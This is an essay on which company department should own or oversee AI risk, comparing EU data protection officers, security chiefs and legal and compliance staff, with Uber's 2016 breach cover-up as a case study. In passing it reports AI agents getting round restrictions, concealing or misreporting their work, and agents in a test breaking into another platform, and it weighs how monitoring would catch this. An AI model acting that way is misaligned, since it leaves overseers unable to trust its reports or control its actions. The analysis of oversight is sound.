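# Which Department Should Own AI Risk: Lessons from the Data Protection Officer

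## What it means to own AI risk, and what a data protection officer does

AI risk is the chance that an AI system harms people inside or outside the company that builds or uses it. Someone in the company has to be responsible for that risk, and companies differ on who. Some choose the security department, which is led by a chief information security officer (CISO) and protects systems and data from attack. Others choose their legal, compliance or privacy staff, or set up a dedicated office.

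Companies had a similar argument over personal data, meaning information about identifiable people. European law settled part of it by requiring many organisations to appoint a data protection officer (DPO) to monitor how they handle such data. In the United States, companies that wanted someone in charge of privacy usually created the post of chief privacy officer (CPO) voluntarily, without the legal protections that a DPO has. Both offices are old enough to have a track record, unlike most offices for AI risk.

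Suppose a recruitment firm uses an AI model to rank job applicants, and one of its engineers notices that the model ranks women below men with the same qualifications. The engineer has to tell someone, and someone has to decide whether to withdraw the model, repair it or keep using it. If that person also has a sales target to meet, it matters a great deal whether anyone else can object, and to whom.

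### Owning a risk and overseeing it

Owning a risk means deciding what to do about it and answering for the result. Overseeing a risk means checking and advising its owners while leaving the decisions to them. At the recruitment firm, the manager of the ranking product owns the risk if she can withdraw the model and her superiors will hold her to account when it goes wrong. A compliance lawyer oversees the risk by testing the model each quarter and reporting the gaps to her.

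Confusing the two roles causes trouble. If the lawyer decides which models go live, he will be judging his own decisions at the next quarterly test. If the firm holds him responsible for discriminatory rankings, it is blaming him for something he had no power to stop. And a product manager whom nobody checks has a strong incentive to believe that the gap is small.

Large companies often keep the two apart with the three lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional association, promotes. Business units are the first line and own the risks of what they sell or run. Specialist staff in compliance, security or risk management are the second line. They write rules, advise the business units and challenge their judgment. Internal audit is the third line and checks the other two for the board. For example, when a bank introduces a model to score loan applications, the lending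 department chooses the model, bears the losses and handles the complaints. Risk staff set the tests that the model must pass before it scores real customers, and they can dispute the lending department's reading of the results. A year later, the auditors check whether anyone ran the tests and tell the board if not.

The scheme, which some researchers want AI developers to adopt too, leaves the hard part open. It does not settle which specialists should do the checking for AI, or whether they can stop a launch or only complain about it. Part of the difficulty is that "AI risk" covers several harms that have little in common:

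- **Theft or misuse of models.** An intruder copies a model's weights, the learned numbers that are enough to run it, or a customer uses the model to write malicious software.
- **Unlawful or discriminatory outputs.** The recruitment firm's rankings belong here, as does a chatbot that gives out someone's private details.
- **Harm to users.** A model gives dangerous medical advice, or encourages a person in distress to hurt themselves.
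- **Models that act against their developers' intentions.** A model that carries out tasks on its own gets round a restriction in order to finish, or conceals what it did.

A CISO's staff would recognise the theft at once and a lawyer would recognise the discrimination, but it is much less clear who should notice when a model conceals things.

### What European law asks of a data protection officer

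The rules on DPOs are in Articles 37 to 39 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, which took effect in May 2018. These articles are short, and most of the practical detail comes from *Guidelines on Data Protection Officers (‘DPOs’)* (2016, revised 2017) by the Article 29 Working Party, then the EU's advisory body on data protection.

Article 37 requires every public authority to appoint a DPO, except courts doing judicial work. It also requires one at any organisation whose core activities require regular and systematic monitoring of people on a large scale, or consist of large-scale processing of sensitive data such as health records or criminal convictions. "Core activities" excludes routine support work such as paying staff. The Article 29 Working Party interprets this to mean that a hospital needs a DPO, because it cannot treat patients safely without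 their records, and so does a company that runs surveillance in shopping centres. A doctor practising alone does not. The DPO must have expert knowledge of data protection law and practice, and can be an employee or an outside contractor. A group of companies can share a DPO if every site can easily reach that person.

The tasks, in Article 39, are to:

- inform and advise the organisation and its staff about their legal duties;
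- monitor whether the organisation obeys the law and its own policies, including how it assigns responsibilities, trains staff and runs audits;
- advise, on request, on data protection impact assessments, which are written studies of what a planned use of data could do to people, and monitor how the organisation carries them out;
- cooperate with the supervisory authority, the public regulator that enforces data protection law in each country, and act as its contact point.

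Nothing on that list gives the DPO the power to decide. The office is unusual because of Article 38, which governs how the organisation must treat the DPO. The organisation must involve the DPO "properly and in a timely manner" in every issue that touches personal data, and must provide resources and access to the data and the operations that use them. Members of the public can contact the DPO directly. The DPO also has four protections.

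The first bars managers from telling the DPO how to do the job. The Article 29 Working Party read this broadly to mean that managers may not dictate what result to reach, how to investigate a complaint, how to interpret the law, or whether to consult the regulator.

The organisation also may not dismiss or penalise the DPO for performing their tasks. Penalties include delaying a promotion or denying a benefit that other employees get, and threatening a penalty counts as well. The protection covers only that work, so an organisation can still dismiss a DPO for theft or harassment. The GDPR has no rules on how or when a DPO's appointment may otherwise end.

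The DPO also reports directly to the highest management level, so that a department head cannot bury unwelcome advice on its way up.

The last protection is against conflicts of interest, in which an officer must judge decisions that he or she made or profits from. DPOs may hold other jobs in the organisation, provided that those jobs create no such conflict. According to the Article 29 Working Party, a DPO cannot hold a position that involves determining the purposes and means of processing personal data, that is, why and how the organisation uses the data. Its rule of thumb was that chief executives, chief operating and financial officers, and heads of marketing, human resources or IT may all have a conflict, as may more junior people who make the same sort of decision.

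The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), adopted much the same test in *X-FAB Dresden GmbH & Co. KG v FC* (2023). The employee in that case chaired the works council, the body that represents staff, and had been DPO for X-FAB and several related companies since 2015. The companies removed him as DPO in December 2017 at the request of the regulator in the state of Thuringia, and X-FAB argued in court that the two posts were incompatible. The court held that a conflict may exist where the DPO's other duties involve determining the objectives and methods of processing. It gave no general list of forbidden combinations, and national courts must look at each case, including how the company is organised. The court also let Germany keep a stricter rule, under which an employer needs just cause to remove a DPO even for reasons unrelated to the DPO's work. But no national rule may keep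 in office a DPO who has a conflict of interest or lacks the qualifications. The court saw all these protections as serving the DPO's "functional independence", and its reasoning makes clear that a conflict of interest defeats that purpose just as pressure from an employer does.

### Why the DPO oversees the risk and does not own it

The company remains responsible. The Article 29 Working Party said that DPOs are not personally responsible when their organisation breaks the law, and that their autonomy gives them no decision-making power beyond their listed tasks.

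Suppose the recruitment firm has a DPO. Ranking applicants by machine is a systematic evaluation of people that can significantly affect them, so Article 35 of the GDPR requires the firm to carry out an impact assessment before the ranking starts and to seek the DPO's advice on the assessment. If the DPO advises against using the model, the firm can still use it. The Article 29 Working Party would then expect the firm to record in the assessment why it rejected the advice, and to let the DPO present a dissenting opinion to top management and to whoever is making the decision.

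Concerns can also go outside the firm. If the assessment points to a high risk that the firm has not reduced, Article 36 obliges the firm to consult the supervisory authority before it begins processing the data. If the authority thinks the plan is unlawful, it has up to eight weeks to give written advice, or fourteen in complex cases, and can also use its enforcement powers. Separately, the DPO may consult the authority on any matter where appropriate, and the DPO's duty of secrecy does not prevent this.

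The three questions that the engineer's discovery raised have fairly definite answers under the GDPR for personal data. The firm must involve the DPO early, but the firm makes the decision. The DPO can raise objections with the firm's top management and the regulator but cannot veto the decision.

A company can be liable whether it ignores its DPO's advice or follows it. *The Data Protection Officer, an ubiquitous role nobody really knows* (Ciclosi and Massacci, 2022) describes twelve typical situations drawn from more than 90 public cases, including one of each kind. Ciclosi had spent five years as DPO for an Italian city. In the first case, a catering company planned to check its employees' Covid certificates. Its DPO advised that it needed an impact assessment first, and the company ignored the advice without recording why. In the second, the DPO wrongly approved a contract with a data-handling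 supplier, and the company accepted the advice without question.

The roles of owner and overseer can also overlap in daily work. The GDPR makes the organisation responsible for keeping a record of how it uses personal data, yet Ciclosi and Massacci found quite a few job advertisements that assign this task to the DPO. The Article 29 Working Party accepts this because the record is useful for monitoring. Still, it is one of several tasks that are formally the organisation's responsibility but that the DPO does in practice.

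In terms of the three lines model, a DPO is second-line staff with some of the independence of an auditor. Ciclosi and Massacci similarly place the DPO between the people who audit a company's compliance and those who advise its management. This position is awkward, and how well the legal protections work in practice is an empirical question.

### Where the two offices came from

Ciclosi and Massacci trace the DPO to Germany's federal data protection act of 1977, which created a forerunner of the role. A European directive of 1995 left the matter to member states. France made the appointment optional, while Italian law had no such role. A 2001 regulation then required each of the EU's own institutions to appoint at least one DPO, in terms close to those the GDPR would later use. The GDPR extended the duty to public bodies and many companies across the Union, which spread the role quickly.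 More than 700,000 organisations had registered a DPO by 2023, according to an estimate by the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), a trade body. The estimate appears in *Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024), a report by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the successor to the Article 29 Working Party.

Germany went further than the GDPR and kept a national duty for ordinary companies to appoint a DPO. Under the version of the statute in force until November 2019, which the CJEU set out in its judgment, a private company needed a DPO once it regularly had at least ten people working on automated processing of personal data. On 4 December 2025 the chancellor and the heads of the state governments resolved to abolish the national duty and rely on Article 37 alone. *Die Rolle der Datenschutzbeauftragten (DSB) stärken* (2025), from BvD, the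 association of German DPOs, objected that companies' duties would stay the same, but management alone would have to meet them and would need to buy legal advice. The association has an obvious interest, but the first half of its point follows from the GDPR itself, since a company keeps its data protection duties whether or not it has a DPO. *Bürokratieabbau per Hintertür* (2026), from the German law blog de lege data, accused the federal interior ministry of striking the duty while keeping quiet about the consequences.

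The GDPR is under revision too. On 22 October 2026, White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states had agreed their position on a package of amendments to EU digital law and would now negotiate the final text.

No general American law required companies to have a CPO, so each company decided what the officer would do, who the officer would report to and how easily the officer could be dismissed. The Article 29 Working Party warned that CPOs may lack the resources or guarantees of independence that the GDPR demands, and that in that case a company must not call them DPOs. A company that voluntarily appoints a DPO takes on all the obligations in Articles 37 to 39. A CPO can still have more power than a DPO. As a senior manager, a CPO may own privacy risk and decide what the company does about it, and that authority would disqualify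 someone from serving as a DPO.

### Who holds AI governance in ordinary companies now

Surveys from 2026 give a rough picture of how companies that do not develop AI assign responsibility for its risks. The surveys are hard to compare because each used "ownership" or "responsibility" to mean something different.

Frimpong and Botchey (2026), in *Where Are the AI Governance Roles?*, examined whether organisations have formal AI governance posts. They surveyed senior managers in six world regions, at 351 organisations that used AI or were introducing it, about governance committees and titles such as chief AI officer, AI ethics officer and algorithmic auditor. Many of the organisations had no formal governance role. Executive-level posts and specialist auditors were rare, and the people who did hold a governance role often lacked authority and resources. The sample is not representative, because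 the researchers chose which organisations to invite and asked recipients to pass the invitation on. But they found some of the organisations by searching for phrases like "responsible AI lead", which should, if anything, have made such roles look more common than they are.

BSI's *The rise of AI accountability* (2026) treats the owner as whoever has primary responsibility for AI strategy, investment and risk together. BSI, the British national standards body, drew mainly on its 2025 survey of more than 850 business leaders in eight countries, including China, Germany, India and the United States. Only 24% reported having an AI governance programme, and 47% reported that formal processes control the use of AI. BSI also reports that 31% of chief executives regard themselves as primarily responsible, but doesn't make clear how many chief executives answered. Elsewhere it found responsibility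 spread among chief AI officers, technology and data chiefs, committees and individual business units. It found little evidence that any of these arrangements prevents failures better than the others.

According to BSI, companies that appoint a chief AI officer typically do so to drive AI strategy and speed up adoption. An officer with that brief may well own AI risk but is poorly placed to oversee it, because they would be checking the consequences of their own programme.

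Schellman's *The Enterprise Accountability Gap* (2026) covers an even narrower kind of ownership, which is who decides whether to buy or adopt an AI tool. Schellman sells compliance assessments, including for AI. It describes its respondents only as "surveyed organizations" and gives no sample size alongside the results. The chief information officer or head of IT makes the decision at 42% of these organizations, a chief data or AI officer at 16%, and the chief executive at 10%. Usually the same executive also takes the blame if the tool causes harm, which Schellman calls a single point of failure.

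That diagnosis seems slightly off, because a company needs an owner, one person who both decides and answers for the result. The more serious problem, which Schellman also observes, is that no second function can challenge the decision. The board often doesn't provide that challenge either, since only 54% of the organisations report to it regularly on AI governance. Schellman recommends that security, legal, compliance and other staff advise the executive on the decision. That would help, but unlike a DPO, those staff would have no guaranteed access to the board and no protection if the executive disliked their advice. The head of IT, the most common decision-maker in Schellman's survey, is also on the Article 29 Working Party's list of people who should not normally be a DPO.

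## The case for the security department

Security departments already do much of what a company would want from whoever owns AI risk. Their staff assume that someone will try to break or misuse a system. They monitor systems around the clock and rehearse how to respond to incidents. They can also cut off an account or a machine at any hour without calling a meeting, which lawyers and committees can rarely do.

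Security staff are also the first to encounter some of the most severe AI risks. If someone copies a model's weights, the evidence is in access logs that security staff read. If a criminal uses AI to break into the company, the security department has to respond as it would to any other intrusion, but faster. AI agents, which are systems that use tools and accounts to carry out tasks on their own, can also behave like intruders. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

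Security leaders increasingly make this case. IANS, a research firm that advises security executives, reports in *The CISO's Expanding AI Mandate* (2026) that in early 2025 security leaders' main decision about AI tools was whether to block them. A year later, IANS was describing CISOs as emerging leaders of AI governance. Splunk's *How CISOs Build Lasting Resilience in the AI Era* makes a more defensive argument, that the business will adopt AI with or without the CISO, so security leaders should guide the adoption. Splunk sells security monitoring software, but the point is fair. In a poll by ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, 81% of respondents said employees were using generative AI. Employees can use public tools without approval, so ISACA's *The AI Security Gap* treats unapproved use ("shadow AI") as a security problem as well as a policy one. Even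 if a policy forbids such use, someone still has to detect it.

Speed is probably the best argument. The CISO of a large American biopharmaceutical company told Deloitte, the consultancy, that companies used to have at least weeks to respond to a new vulnerability and that the time is now "getting down to hours". A department that reviews models once a quarter can't respond that quickly.

### How security staff handle a risk

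Suppose a company has trained its own model and wants to keep the weights from being stolen. Its security staff would work through roughly five steps.

1. **Asset.** They list what needs protecting and where it is. The weights may sit on the training machines, on the servers that answer customers and in a forgotten backup.
2. **Threat.** They ask who might want the weights and how that person could get them. A criminal group might buy an engineer's password, or an engineer might leave for a competitor and take a copy.
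3. **Control.** They make each route harder. They encrypt the files, reduce the number of accounts that can open them and limit how much data can leave the network at once.
4. **Monitoring.** They log every access and set alarms for odd ones, such as a large transfer at three in the morning by someone who normally works on billing.
5. **Response.** When an alarm goes off, they suspend the account, isolate the machine, work out what the intruder took and close the gap. What they learn changes the list of threats.

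The same steps suit an AI agent quite well, because an agent resembles an employee with a login. Deloitte wants companies to watch for agents that use tools or data in unusual ways, try to gain extra permissions or depart from their goals. It also wants companies to decide beforehand which actions need a human's approval and which events should pause the agent.

Many of the rules that security departments already follow also apply to AI. *Interplay of ISMS and AIMS in context of the EU AI Act* (Pötsch, 2024) compared the equipment, data and processes behind common AI systems with the security catalogue of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security. Existing parts of the catalogue, such as those on cloud services, outsourcing and backups, covered much of what the AI systems needed. Pötsch proposed four new parts to fill the gaps, on AI governance, data, models and the platforms that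 run them. The comparison suggests that a company could extend its existing security management instead of starting again, but it was done on paper and doesn't show that a security department would apply the additions well.

### Harms that the sequence misses

The recruitment firm's model ranks women below equally qualified men, but security staff would see no sign of a problem. Nobody has attacked the model, everyone who uses it has permission, and the logs show it working normally. The list of assets includes the model but not the applicants' chances of a job. Security staff could switch the model off within minutes, but their monitoring would give them no reason to do so.

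The table applies the sequence to the main kinds of harm.

| Harm | What security staff would probably notice | What they could easily miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone steals model weights | Unusual access or a large outgoing transfer | A slow theft by someone with legitimate access |
| A customer uses the model to write malicious software | Suspicious accounts or patterns of requests | Requests that look like ordinary programming |
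| An agent gets round a restriction | New permissions, unexpected tools or data | An agent that keeps within its permissions and misreports its work |
| A model discriminates | Nothing | The discrimination |
| A chatbot gives dangerous medical advice | An outsider tricking it into doing so | Bad advice in ordinary use |

The third row matters most for advanced AI. Security monitoring is good at comparing what an account did with what it was allowed to do, but an agent that falsely tells its user it ran a test may never exceed its permissions. Deloitte's list does include departures from an agent's goals. To spot one, someone has to know the goal and judge whether the agent's work served it, which is closer to reviewing an employee's work than to detecting an intruder.

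A defender of the security department could reply that the firm can add "unfair ranking" to its list of threats, measure the gap between men and women every week and set an alarm. That would work, and security staff might run the alarm more reliably than anyone else. But someone must first think of the threat and then decide how large a gap is unacceptable, which takes knowledge of discrimination law and hiring. People trained to look for intruders may not think of unfair ranking, much as some engineers treat privacy as keeping outsiders away from data.

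Writers on security and risk draw a similar boundary. Pötsch's four additions deal with the security side of trustworthy AI, and he writes that AI governance should also cover aspects of transparency beyond the CISO's remit. In 2023, KPMG's *The C-suite's dilemma* listed security as one of eight principles for responsible AI, separate from fairness, privacy and safety. It defined safety as a product working as intended without harming people, property or the environment, so even a perfectly secure model can be unsafe.

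### Whether companies give security the job

Surveys disagree about how much AI governance work CISOs do. Echelon Cyber, a security consultancy, cites a 2026 Splunk survey of 650 security leaders in which nearly all had taken on AI governance duties. But Security Magazine reported a survey by the company Acuvity AI in which few CISOs were in charge of even the narrower job of securing AI. Chief information officers (CIOs), who run IT, led that work at 29% of enterprises, and CISOs came fourth at 14.5%. Part of the gap may come from who answered, since security leaders are likely to report any share of the work they do. Having some AI duties is also much less than being in charge. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, 54% of organisations can't say who owns AI governance.

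Security leaders' responsibility has also grown faster than their authority. In Splunk's survey, 79% of the security leaders said their roles had expanded beyond what their mandates and resources could support. Echelon Cyber says most CISOs have no say in which AI tools the purchasing department picks or how business units use them, yet they take the blame if a tool fails. IANS's *AI Governance is Advancing While the Attack Surface Expands* (2026) similarly describes security teams as responsible for decisions they didn't make.

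Even security's power to switch off AI systems is less certain than advocates of security ownership assume. BriefGlance's *AI Security Lags* reports that in a 2026 ISACA poll of more than 3,400 professionals in security, audit and related fields, 56% did not know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system during a security incident. This could be a reason to put security in charge, because the department specialises in stopping systems quickly. It also means that naming the CISO as owner would not be enough to give many companies a working way to shut AI systems down.

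*CISOs say AI risk falls with stronger security programmes* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports on a survey in which IANS and the recruiter Artico Search asked 113 CISOs how risky AI currently was for their organisations. The average rating was 3.7 out of 10 where the company's AI security programme was mature and 7.8 where it was immature. These ratings reflect how exposed CISOs feel, and a CISO who has built a good programme against theft and intrusion may feel safe while a model discriminates against customers. The CISOs' confidence about the next two years depended less on security controls alone and more on matters such as whether the company had a clear owner for AI governance.

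Deloitte surveyed 662 senior technology leaders between December 2025 and February 2026 and concludes that the CISO should coordinate the management of AI risk without owning all of it. It recommends naming a business owner, a technical owner and someone to oversee the risk for each significant use of AI, and writing down who can approve, pause or restrict the system. The CISO would design the controls and the rules for escalating problems, and the business owner would answer for the result. This division of labour seems right to me, though it depends on security staff working closely with lawyers and compliance staff. Only 11% of the leaders surveyed counted legal, compliance and risk functions as critical to achieving their objectives.

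### Where the CISO reports

A CISO who is supposed to challenge the business needs a boss who will listen, but the role began low in the organization. IANS's *What is the Ideal CISO Reporting Structure?* (2025) describes a typical path in which security starts as a specialism within IT operations and becomes a team with its own manager. The head of that team then becomes a CISO reporting to the CIO, and may eventually become an executive at the CIO's level.

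Many companies never move past having the CISO report to the CIO. Infosecurity Magazine's *Can the CISO Reporting Line Reveal Intel on Data Breach Causation?* cites ISACA surveys in which over 30% of security professionals reported up through the CIO. It describes this as a conflict of interest, because the CIO wants to collect as much valuable data as possible, while the CISO wants to keep the amount small enough to protect at a reasonable cost. A CIO who manages the CISO decides which rules the CISO may apply. AI could make the conflict sharper, because the CIO is often the person who buys it.

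Reporting to the chief executive avoids that problem. The security chief of Kodiak Robotics, a self-driving truck company, told Fortune (2024) that he reports to the chief executive because security concerns the whole business. But access doesn't guarantee influence, and Fortune also suggested that CISOs hold themselves back by saying "stop" too often to chief executives who want to move ahead.

It is unclear whether the reporting line affects how secure a company is, and there is little evidence. TechTarget's *Why the ideal CISO reporting structure is highest level* states that security is less successful where the CISO's boss does not report directly to the chief executive. Practitioners have argued about this for years. In 2014, after a large data breach, the American retailer Target announced that its CISO would report to the CIO. Two security experts, Stephen Northcutt and Shawn Henry,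 argued that this would weaken the CISO's position. A third, John Pescatore, replied that there was "zero real-world correlation" between that reporting line and better or worse security. A post on the BreachExchange mailing list objected that data did favour moving the CISO out of the CIO's office.

Even a large survey would have trouble settling the argument, because cause and effect can run in either direction. A company may promote its CISO because it has just suffered a breach, which would link senior CISOs with bad security records. A board that worries about attacks may both promote the CISO and raise the security budget, and the promotion would then get credit for the effects of the spending. A more powerful CISO may also find and report breaches that a weaker one would have missed, which would make the better arrangement look worse. A convincing study would follow companies before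 and after they moved the CISO and compare them with similar companies that didn't. It would also need a measure of security that doesn't depend on companies noticing their own breaches. Without such studies, the case for a senior CISO rests mainly on the conflict of interest, which is a good argument but doesn't show how much safer the change would make a company.

### Uber's 2016 breach

One of the best-known failures by a security chief happened even though he held a senior post. In 2014 a hacker found a login key for Uber's cloud storage in publicly visible code and downloaded sensitive data on tens of thousands of drivers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection regulator, began investigating Uber's data security. In 2015 Uber hired Joseph Sullivan, a former federal prosecutor of computer crime, as chief security officer. According to the opinion in the Ninth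 Circuit's *Appendix to the Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), Sullivan became closely involved in Uber's response to the FTC. He gave its staff a presentation and supervised at least two official statements. In August 2016 he took on the additional title of deputy general counsel, and on 4 November he testified to the FTC.

Ten days after Joe Sullivan testified, hackers emailed him. They had found the same type of key in much the same way and had taken the unencrypted names and licence numbers of about 600,000 drivers. They also had the personal details of 57 million customers, according to *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan* (2025).

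Sullivan understood the connection with the FTC's investigation. He commented in the response team's log that the breach might "play very badly based on previous assertions", which a witness at his trial took to mean the company's assertions to the FTC. He told a subordinate, "This can't get out." He then asked Craig Clark, an Uber lawyer who reported to him, how to fit the breach into the company's bug bounty programme, which rewarded outsiders for reporting security flaws. Uber's usual maximum reward was $10,000, but it paid these hackers $100,000. They agreed to delete the data and signed a non-disclosure agreement stating that they had not taken or stored any. When Clark pointed out that this was untrue, Sullivan said the wording would stay.

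Sullivan told the chief executive, Travis Kalanick, that the hackers had signed. He did not tell the general counsel, but he told other employees that he had. He also approved new statements to the FTC that Uber's cloud data was encrypted. When Dara Khosrowshahi took over as chief executive in 2017, Sullivan told him that the hackers had downloaded nothing. Khosrowshahi found out the truth, fired Sullivan and disclosed the breach about a year after it happened.

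In 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's proceeding and of misprision of a felony, which means concealing a serious crime one knows about. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation, 200 hours of community service and a $50,000 fine. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, upheld the convictions in March 2025 and issued an amended opinion that November. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear his final appeal in its *Order List* (2026) of 29 June.

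Sullivan's lawyers dispute this account. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Swaminathan, Waldman and Cariello (2026) wrote that the government had convicted him of "the crime of doing his job". They said that Kalanick approved the payment, that 31 other employees knew of the incident as it unfolded, that Uber's in-house lawyers were responsible for deciding whether to disclose it, and that nobody spread the stolen data. An earlier defence petition, quoted in MLex's *Former Uber security officer asks US appeals court to revisit conviction* (2025), said the government had never before prosecuted an individual over how a company handled a cybersecurity incident.

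The government's lawyers, Sauer, Duva and Laing (2026), answered in *Brief for the United States in Opposition* that Sullivan had authorised a false statement to the FTC, and that his employer showed it didn't think this was his job by firing him. The judge had given Sullivan a light sentence, but said that "misguided loyalty to an employer" was no excuse and that the next defendant in a similar case would go to prison.

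Much of the fault was clearly Sullivan's own. Most security chiefs would not insist on a false sentence in a contract or mislead a new chief executive, and one prosecution can't show how often security departments hide things. But his position made concealment tempting. He was in charge of the security that had failed, he led the response, and he had just given the regulator sworn testimony about Uber's security practices, so any honest report would have reflected badly on his own work. The usual habits of incident response probably made concealment easier too. Security staff limit who knows about an attack while they are dealing with it, and at Uber this also kept the news from people who might have objected.

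The episode went rather well if judged only as a security response. The team traced the hackers and got them to promise to delete the data. At sentencing the judge called it "a very successful effort" in which "the breach was bottled up". The defence took this as a rejection of the cover-up claim, while the government said the judge had merely observed that the concealment worked. Either way, the drivers did not learn for a year that the hackers had taken their licence numbers.

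The same thing could happen with AI. If a CISO had approved the controls on an agent that later broke into another company's systems, the CISO would have to contain the agent, and telling the other company would mean admitting that the controls had failed. Someone outside the security department would need to know about the incident and be free to report it. Giving that role to lawyers would not have been enough at Uber. Clark came up with the legal theory for treating the hackers as part of the bug bounty programme, and according to Sullivan's own lawyers, two in-house lawyers knew about the breach, one of whom was managing the FTC's investigation for the company.

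## The case for the legal, compliance and privacy departments

Companies give lawyers, compliance officers and privacy staff a large share of the work on AI risk, often for good reasons, even though Uber's in-house lawyers did not prevent the cover-up. One reason is that some of the work is legal. The EU's AI Act, which became law in August 2024, treats software that ranks job applicants as high-risk. It puts most of the duties on whoever builds or modifies a system and places it on the market. If the recruitment firm bought its model, altered it and now sells it to other employers, it may have taken on those duties without noticing. A lawyer would probably spot these new duties, which a security analyst would probably miss.

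These departments also have procedures that suit AI. Companies that build their AI programmes out of their privacy programmes often just add questions about AI to their existing impact assessments (Sentinella, Fuelle and colleagues, *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*, 2025). At the recruitment firm, this assessment would take place before the firm used the model to rank candidates. A reviewer who asked for results by sex would then find the gap between men and women, whereas security monitoring could run for years without detecting it. The firm's record of how it uses personal data could also serve as a first list of its AI systems, although it would leave out any that use no personal data, such as a model that predicts when a machine will fail.

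Privacy staff are used to dealing with regulators and senior managers too. CEDPO, a confederation of European data protection associations, surveyed 1,120 DPOs in spring 2024. According to Gaullier, Gilligan and colleagues' *In the DPO's Own Words*, 92% of them acted as the regulator's point of contact and 82% could freely contact the board or senior management. Many CISOs, by contrast, have to go through the CIO. Still, 52% of the DPOs reported to top management only once or twice a year.

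### How much AI work privacy offices already have

Privacy offices took on AI governance early. IAPP's *Professionalizing Organizational AI Governance Report* (2024) found that 63% of organisations had assigned AI governance work to their privacy staff. Later that year, *Privacy Governance Report 2024* (Jones, Kanthasamy and colleagues, 2024) found that 69% of chief privacy officers had acquired responsibility for AI governance, and that 55% of privacy professionals worked in functions with that responsibility. In the IAPP's salary survey for 2025–26, which Troester-Falk cites in *When AI governance lands on privacy's desk*, 68% of privacy professionals had taken on some of this work. The survey questions differed too much for these figures to show a trend, but all are high.

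But having some responsibility is much weaker than being in charge. When the IAPP asked more than 670 people in spring 2024 which function had primary responsibility for AI governance, 22% said privacy, 22% said legal and compliance, 17% said IT and only 5% said security. In a 2026 survey of more than 120 in-house legal professionals, reported in Lexology PRO's *Who owns AI risk when nobody fully owns AI governance?* (2026), 20% said the legal department was the primary owner.

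In the IAPP's survey, 67% of respondents whose privacy function led on AI were confident that their organisation could comply with the AI Act, which Sentinella and colleagues describe as significantly more than elsewhere. AdExchanger's *Who Actually Owns AI Governance?* appears to misread this result, giving 67% as the share of companies where privacy has primary responsibility. The result is weak evidence that privacy offices do the job better, because the IAPP ran the survey before the Act became law and respondents were only predicting their compliance. Many of them also work in privacy. Ashley Casovan, who runs the IAPP's AI centre, told AdExchanger that this introduces "a little bias" and that companies have no consistent model yet.

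DPOs seem to want the work. In CEDPO's survey, 72% thought that DPOs should oversee how organisations implement laws such as the AI Act. Some of them may have wanted only a partial role, because Gaullier and colleagues also report 47% for "partially". In the same survey, 59% were in favour of the DPO evolving into a "data governance officer" and 39% were against.

Surveys that record only whether privacy staff have "responsibility for AI governance" don't show whether those staff check AI systems or make decisions about them. A chief privacy officer could do either, but a DPO who decided which systems go live would have a conflict of interest, which the GDPR forbids.

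Privacy offices may also lack the staff. In CEDPO's survey, 42% of DPOs worked with no support. ISACA's *State of Privacy 2026* (2026) covers more than 1,800 privacy professionals worldwide. Of these, 43% said their budget was too small and 65% found their job more stressful than five years earlier. The most common source of stress was how fast technology changes. A company that makes such an office responsible for AI risk without hiring anyone may get worse privacy work as well as weak AI oversight.

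### Counsel, compliance and privacy

Companies often group the legal, compliance and privacy departments together, and in a small company one person may do all three jobs. But the engineer who noticed the recruitment firm's unfair rankings would get quite different reactions from each department.

The general counsel is the company's chief lawyer, and the company is the client. Counsel would want to know whether the rankings broke discrimination law, who might sue and what the company should say. Counsel might well advise withdrawing the model at once, because continuing to use it would make a lawsuit worse. But the rejected women might sue, and counsel's duty is to defend the company against them.

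A compliance officer checks whether the firm obeys the law and its own rules. For example, the officer might check whether anyone tested the model before launch, as the firm's policy required, whether the product manager signed the form, and whether the form was accurate. These checks can uncover a lot that the product team would rather not discuss. They work less well if the rules are poor, because a model can pass every test the policy requires and still treat people badly.

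Privacy staff start with the people whose data the firm uses. They would ask what happened to the applicants, whether the firm needed all that information about them, and how someone could challenge a ranking. Troester-Falk, who runs a privacy business, points out that privacy work included fairness reviews and checks for discriminatory effects long before anyone called them AI governance. But privacy work depends on personal data being involved. If a customer uses a model to write malicious software, the victims' data may not be in the company's systems, and privacy staff would have little to assess.

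Giving AI risk to the legal department can mean giving it to someone who protects the company or to someone who looks out for the people its AI affects. The two often agree, since harming people costs the company money. They are most likely to disagree when the AI harms people but nobody outside the company knows about it.

### Whether compliance should report to the general counsel

American regulators and companies have argued about a version of this problem for more than twenty years, mostly in health care. In 2003 Senator Charles Grassley attacked Tenet Healthcare, a hospital chain under federal investigation, for having one person serve as both general counsel and chief compliance officer. When the drug company Pfizer settled a case over illegal marketing in 2009, its agreement with the inspector general of the federal health department barred it from placing the chief compliance officer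 under the general counsel. The inspector general's voluntary 2023 guidance recommends that compliance officers throughout the health sector report to the chief executive or the board, and that they neither lead the legal department nor give the company legal advice.

The Department of Justice is less strict and doesn't require any particular structure. It tells prosecutors assessing a company's compliance programme to ask where the compliance function sits, and whether its staff have enough seniority, resources and access to the board.

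The main argument for separating compliance from legal is that the two jobs conflict when something goes wrong. A compliance officer should find the problem and tell the board, while the general counsel has to limit the company's liability and may have approved the conduct. If the compliance officer reports to the general counsel, the general counsel can decide how much of the bad news reaches the board and how it is worded.

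Defenders of combining the legal and compliance departments, including Ben Heineman, a former general counsel of General Electric, argue that most compliance questions depend on what the law means, so two separate departments will duplicate work and sometimes give managers contradictory answers. A general counsel also tends to have more influence over the chief executive than a compliance officer, so a compliance department that loses the general counsel's protection may have less power even if its reporting line improves. American securities rules already require lawyers for listed companies to report evidence of serious violations to their superiors, and to go to the board if the response is inadequate.

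Both sides have a point, and they disagree partly about what makes an overseer effective. Separation makes it harder for one executive to block a report, but managers can still ignore it. Whoever checks AI systems should probably at least be able to reach the board without the general counsel's permission. A company can arrange that under either structure, although it is easier to verify when the checker doesn't depend on the general counsel for salary and promotion. Lawyers can also depend on the people whose work they check. At Uber, Clark reported to the security chief whose work was at issue.

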